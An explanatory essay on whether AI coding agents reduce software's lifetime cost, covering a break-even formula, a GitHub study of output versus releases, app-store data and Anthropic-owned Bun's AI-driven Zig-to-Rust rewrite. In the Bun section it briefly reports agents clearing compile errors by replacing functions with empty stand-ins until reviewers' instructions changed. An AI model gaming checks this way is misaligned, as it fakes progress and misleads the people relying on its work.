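The available data don't yet show whether a change written with AI is more likely to fail than one written without it. To find out, a company would have to record who or what wrote each change and trace each failure to the change that caused it, and many companies do neither reliably. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a JetBrains survey in which teams that used AI reported difficulty tracking which changes it had made and said that the volume of changes made reliability hard to assess.

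Comparing AI-written code with human-only code is also getting harder. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that AI now writes more than half of merged code. DX sells measurement tools to engineering teams, but if the figure is even roughly right, there is less and less human-only code to compare with, and what remains may increasingly be the awkward work that developers prefer not to delegate.

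There is stronger evidence that total failures have increased at many companies. DORA's surveys and Faros's data both suggest this, and more changes would cause more failures even if each change were only as risky as before. The firms Chen and Stratton studied may have avoided the increase by checking more. To get a firmer answer, a company could introduce agents team by team in random order, then compare the number and severity of incidents that reached users between teams with and without agents. The count should include problems that go unnoticed for weeks, like Leo's cancelled appointment.

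## What the software costs over its lifetime

AI makes software cheaper if the time it saves on drafting exceeds the time it adds to later work. If drafting is 30% of the work and AI makes it three times faster, about 29% more work at the other stages cancels the gain. Nobody has measured that extra work over a program's lifetime. The broadest evidence comes from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, who wrote many times as much code after adopting AI tools but published only about 30% more releases. Cheap rewriting might make old code less of a burden. In May 2026 an engineer used AI agents to translate a program of 535,000 lines into another language in 11 days, although the first stable release came three months later.

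### The break-even point

Suppose drafting is a share p of the work and AI makes it s times faster, while the rest of the work grows by a factor g. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, drafting now takes p/s and everything else takes (1 − p)g. The arithmetic is that of Amdahl's law, except that the other stages can now grow. AI saves time as long as the two parts add up to less than one, so the gain disappears when

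g = 1 + p(1 − 1/s) / (1 − p)

Dividing the time saved on drafting by the time spent on other work shows how much the other work can grow before it cancels the saving. The hospital's reminder feature took 40 hours, 12 of them drafting. An agent that drafts three times as fast cuts the 12 hours to four and saves eight. The other 28 hours can then grow by 29%, to 36, before the total is back to 40. Even an instant draft would save only 12 hours, and 43% more work elsewhere would cancel that.

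| Drafting's share of the work | Extra other work that cancels a threefold speed-up | Extra other work that cancels an instant draft |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 30% | 29% | 43% |
| 60% | 100% | 150% |

The total time saved depends more on how much of the work is drafting than on how fast the agent is. When drafting is a small share, a slightly longer review or one extra debugging session can take as much time as the agent saved.

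When maintenance is counted, a smaller increase in the other work is enough to cancel the time saved on the first draft. If the reminder feature needs another 40 hours of work after its release, the first draft was only 12 hours out of 80, and the eight hours saved are lost once the other 68 grow by 12%. But maintenance includes drafting too. If 12 of the later 40 hours are drafting, and the agent cuts those to four as well, the team saves 16 hours, and the remaining 56 can again grow by 29% before the savings are gone. A team that uses AI only for the first version can therefore absorb much less extra work than one that also uses it for later changes.

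The value of g is unknown. Chen and Stratton's estimates imply that firms spent about 26% more review labour on each finished task after adopting agents. They call the rise in finished tasks borderline, and if there was no rise, the increase in review labour per task would be 43%. Review is only one of the other stages, and AI may have shortened some of the rest. In the 2024 experiment by Borg and colleagues, developers took about as long to extend code written with AI as code written without it.

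The formula also treats an hour saved now as equal to an hour spent later, but a business may value them differently. Winters and colleagues compare two teams that produce the same improvements, one releasing them daily and the other quarterly. They estimate that daily releases can provide up to 50% more value over time, because people start using each improvement sooner. A company might therefore accept a higher total cost in return for an earlier release. On the other hand, the formula leaves out losses such as a damaged reputation. Winters and colleagues distinguish such losses from the cost of repairing faults before release, which comes out of salaries the company was going to pay anyway.

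### From extra code to extra releases

Demirer and colleagues studied how much of the extra code became published software. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on who used Copilot, and identified users of other tools from traces such as a Claude Code settings file.

Developers often try a new tool when they are already busy, so comparing their output before and after would attribute to the tool work they were going to do anyway. Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who had never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the partner's record from the earlier year because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI privately. They then measured how much each developer's weekly output changed from that developer's earlier average.

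The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agent beside the developer | Agent working alone | All three added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
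| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

The gains shrink at almost every step from writing code to releasing it to users. Agents working beside developers were associated with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. Lines are the least reliable measure because agents often write longer code for the same job, but longer code does not explain why the gain in commits is also about five times the gain in releases.

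The last column adds up effects that Demirer and colleagues measured on different groups of developers, some in 2022 and others in 2025. The total for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because these agents cannot publish a release and the researchers could not isolate their contribution. The release figures also cover only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, so they may miss people who published their first program because AI made it possible.

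To check whether they were just measuring busy periods, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had no lasting effect on commits. After developers adopted Docker, which packages software to run the same way on any computer, commits rose by a lasting 23%. Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as the most that the timing of adoption could explain, far below the 109% for agents beside the developer. The gap between the two years still leaves some doubt, because any other change in how developers used GitHub would count as an effect of AI.

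Release gains also differed by tool. Claude Code's adopters published 29% more releases, while the estimates for the agents in Copilot and Codex were close to zero. The researchers could not tell whether the difference came from the tools or from the people who chose them. Among Claude Code's earliest adopters, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the averages probably understate how much current agents increase the amount of code written.

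The study provides little evidence about maintenance because it followed each developer for about 30 weeks, long enough to see a release but not the years of changes after it. Demirer and colleagues also note that they could judge quality only from ratings and downloads, and had no data on software that companies write for themselves, such as the hospital's.

### More apps without more users

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces to see whether people used the extra software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, new apps fell for a long time, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no increase.

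Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. For Chrome, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were worse or whether people had no more time for apps than before and no easy way to find new ones. They add that users may take longer than a few months to discover an app.

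Much of the extra output may never cost much to maintain, because nobody requests changes to apps that go unused. Unused apps are also weak evidence that AI has made useful software cheaper.

### Why more code adds less and less output

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with their model of production in layers. They put σ, the elasticity of substitution between extra code and human effort, at 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and 0.25 is close to zero.

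If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the input from below, and a σ of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. For example, if code and human effort have equal weight, θ is 0.5. If AI then doubles the supply of code, A^ρ is 1/8 and the bracket comes to 0.5625. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.21, so twice as much code produces about 21% more output. If the supply of code grows without limit, A^ρ shrinks to zero, the bracket falls to 0.5, and output rises by only 26%, so the first doubling provides about four-fifths of the possible gain.

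The ceiling depends heavily on the weight, θ, and rises to 59% when θ is 0.75, the value that best fits the data. The output of each stage then goes into the next, and the gain shrinks again. With the fitted values, the 228% rise in lines of code from autocomplete would lead to about 9% more releases, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues observed. The 741% rise from agents working beside the developer would also lead to about 9% more, but the observed gain was 20%. A likely reason is that agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising a change for its reviewer.

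The value of 0.25 is a rough guide, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. They fitted two numbers to five results from 2022 autocomplete and assumed that both were the same at every stage. The model also holds human effort fixed, although companies can move people between stages. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to use smaller teams for writing code and shift resources to merging, releasing and maintaining it. Chen and Stratton's projection to 2031 is consistent with this advice, since output rises far more when review speeds up along with coding.

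### The case for rewriting old code

All these calculations assume that teams keep and maintain old code. If a team can replace a bad program cheaply, the debt in it matters less. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls that the software writer Joel Spolsky warned in 2000 against rewriting programs from scratch, and argues that coding agents change the calculation. In a related comment that Willison quoted in May 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, said that choosing a programming language used to tie a project to it but increasingly does not.

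Rewrites were risky partly because the old program kept changing. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a developer who estimates that a rewrite will take nine months. By then, users have asked for new features in the old version, which the new one also needs, so the project can end up taking more than two years. If the rewrite takes days, the old version has little time to change.

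The best-documented example is Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory themselves. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because its code released memory too early, twice or never. The Rust language rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. Sumner writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the team would never have attempted the move by hand, because it would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they could have done nothing else. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model for the rewrite, so the company had an interest in the project succeeding.

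Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and a fourth corrected them. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. The first complete translation produced some 16,000 errors when the agents tried to compile it into a program that could run, and Sumner had them work through the errors as a list. At one point, agents removed errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions.

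The agents then worked until all of Bun's own tests passed on the six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. They had translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. That figure covers costs only up to 14 May 2026, when Sumner merged the result.

### What upkeep followed

The Rust version did fix many bugs in the last Zig version, and Sumner had counted 128 of them by July. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, had struggled with memory leaks and lost database connections. It launched a public test of its service on the Rust version because that version did better in its tests.

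The translation also introduced new faults. Sumner listed 19 known regressions, all fixed by July. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line checked a result and added a file to a list. In Zig the line always ran, but Rust drops that kind of check from the version users receive, so the file was never added. Another fault came from a temporary number an agent had filled in, which cut the limit on long file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects hit the lower limit. A third was an old mistake in the Zig code that the agents had copied.

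After the merge, Sumner's team ran 11 rounds of security review. It also set up a system that feeds random input to parts of the program around the clock and has Claude propose repairs, which people review. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's protections do not fully apply, and the team plans to reduce that share.

*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), the first stable Rust release, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The Bun team also added features in those weeks, so the port did not cause all of the delay. But the 11 days of translation took up about a tenth of the time from the start of the port to its release. That total was still shorter than the year Sumner had expected the work to take by hand.

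In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a Bun user, complains that Sumner promised the release for 7 July and then repeatedly postponed it. In the month before it came out, one automated account had made 15,800 commits and Sumner 790, and more than 5,000 pull requests were waiting. Piirainen thinks the same AI effort might have gone into improving the Zig code. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) argues that the quality of Bun's code was the main problem even before the port. Kelley created Zig and has a stake in that view, but a line-by-line translation does keep the original design, including any faults.

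Ordinary maintenance of Bun has continued since the port to Rust. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced new features and 166 fixed issues on 10 October, but does not distinguish faults introduced by the port from older ones. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) reports that the next version, 1.4.4, included a newer copy of an outside component for decompressing data and removed a compromised certificate that Bun had used to decide which websites to trust. Removing the certificate was ordinary adaptive maintenance that would have been needed in any language.

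### Why a rewrite is easier to check than a new design

A rewrite begins with a program that already does the job. When the agents working on Bun needed to know how a function should handle an unusual case, they could read the Zig version or run it. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they worked unchanged on the new version. On one system, the tests made about 1.39 million separate checks. Users' bug reports and developers' fixes had helped build up these checks over years. Michels and colleagues expect AI to do well on this kind of task because the answer is easy to verify.

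The hospital's reminder feature had no earlier program to show what should happen when a patient moves an appointment, so the agent had to guess, and it based its tests on the same guess. A rewrite of the feature in another language would be easy to check against the original, but the new version would have the same fault.

Gergely lists what a rewrite like Bun's needs: an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. The tests are probably the hardest of these to get for an old system. The hospital's twelve-year-old booking system would benefit most from a rewrite, but nobody has written down half of what it does, and the receptionists' spreadsheet depends on details that no test covers. The team could record real bookings, run them through both versions and compare the results. That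 would catch many differences, but only in situations that came up during the recording.

Translating a program also leaves it about the same size. Bun went from 535,000 lines of Zig to about 780,000 of Rust, although the first count excludes comments and the second may include them. In SlopCodeBench, program length was the best predictor of the next change's cost. A rewrite would have to simplify the design to lower that cost, but the old program would then be a less reliable guide to whether the new one was correct.

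### The price of AI

AI itself costs money, and the break-even formula can include it. If c is the AI bill as a share of what the whole job used to cost, the gain disappears when

g = 1 + (p(1 − 1/s) − c) / (1 − p)

Suppose a developer's time costs the hospital $100 an hour, so the 40-hour feature used to cost $4,000. If the agent's bill is $200, c is 0.05, and the other work can grow by only 21% instead of 29%.

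If the price of the same AI work fell tenfold in a year, the $200 bill would drop to $20 and the margin would return to 28%. Further price cuts would raise the margin only slightly, because most of the remaining cost is people's time. The hospital's bill might fall by less if its developers moved to stronger models and ran more agents.

Teams that expect lower prices also have a reason to put off repairs. If cleaning up a messy module costs $10,000 in AI use and $10,000 in reviewers' time this year, and AI prices fall tenfold, the same job will cost $11,000 next year. Better models might also need less supervision. But everyone who changes the module in the meantime has to work around the mess, and any fault in it keeps affecting users. Waiting makes sense for code that rarely changes, but much less sense for the hospital's booking system, which several teams change every month.

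### Who pays later

How much the later work matters depends on how long the software stays in use. The shares in this table are invented, except the last, which follows from the earlier example where half of all effort comes after release.

| Software | First draft's share of expected work | Extra other work that cancels a threefold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Throwaway tool | 80% | 267% |
| Start-up's first product | 33% | 33% |
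| Long-lived system | 15% | 12% |

A hospital analyst who needs to merge two lists of patients once can ask an agent for a script, check the result and delete the script. Almost all the work is drafting, so AI is nearly certain to save time. The risks are that other people may rely on the merged list after the script is gone, and that somebody may keep the script and run it every month.

For a start-up, the later work may never happen. Suppose its first product takes 100 hours to draft and 100 to test and release, and would need 400 hours of maintenance if it succeeded. If one such product in four succeeds, the expected maintenance is 100 hours, so drafting is 33% of the expected work, as the table shows. Drafting three times faster saves 67 hours. Before the launch, that is worthwhile on average even if the rest of the work grows by a quarter, or 50 hours. But a product that succeeds has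 500 hours of other work, and an increase of about 13% uses up the saving. Founders can reasonably choose speed and still leave a successful company with a program that takes more work overall than one written more slowly. By then some of the founders may have left, and the extra work will fall to new staff or the company's buyer.

The first draft is a small part of the cost of a long-lived system, so AI has to help with maintenance to reduce that cost much. That may well happen, since agents can already make many later changes. But faster drafting often saves time for some people and adds work for others. If the hospital pays a contractor a fixed price for the reminder feature, the contractor keeps the eight hours saved on drafting. The hospital's own developers spend the extra hours on debugging. Its receptionists also spend hours phoning patients who never got a text, and developers' timesheets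 would not include that time.

Buying software usually leaves maintenance with the seller, who can spread it over many customers. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out what an organisation takes on when it builds a tool with agents instead:

cost of building = B + V + M + (hosting and maintenance for each month of use) + λF

B is the cost of writing the tool, V the cost of verifying it, M the cost of moving to it, and λF the expected cost of failures. A buyer instead pays for the subscription, plus the costs of connecting the product to other systems, administering it and being tied to the seller. Agents have clearly lowered B, but Malo and colleagues consider it an open question whether agents also lower verification, maintenance and failure costs. They expect narrow tools, such as one that merges PDF files, to become worth building before large or regulated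 systems do.

Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the tool with coding agents. The survey did not measure how much money these organisations saved or whether the tools work reliably. Bought software's share of US investment has kept rising. An organisation that cancels a subscription sees the saving on its next bill, while maintaining the replacement adds small expenses over years, mostly for its own employees' time.
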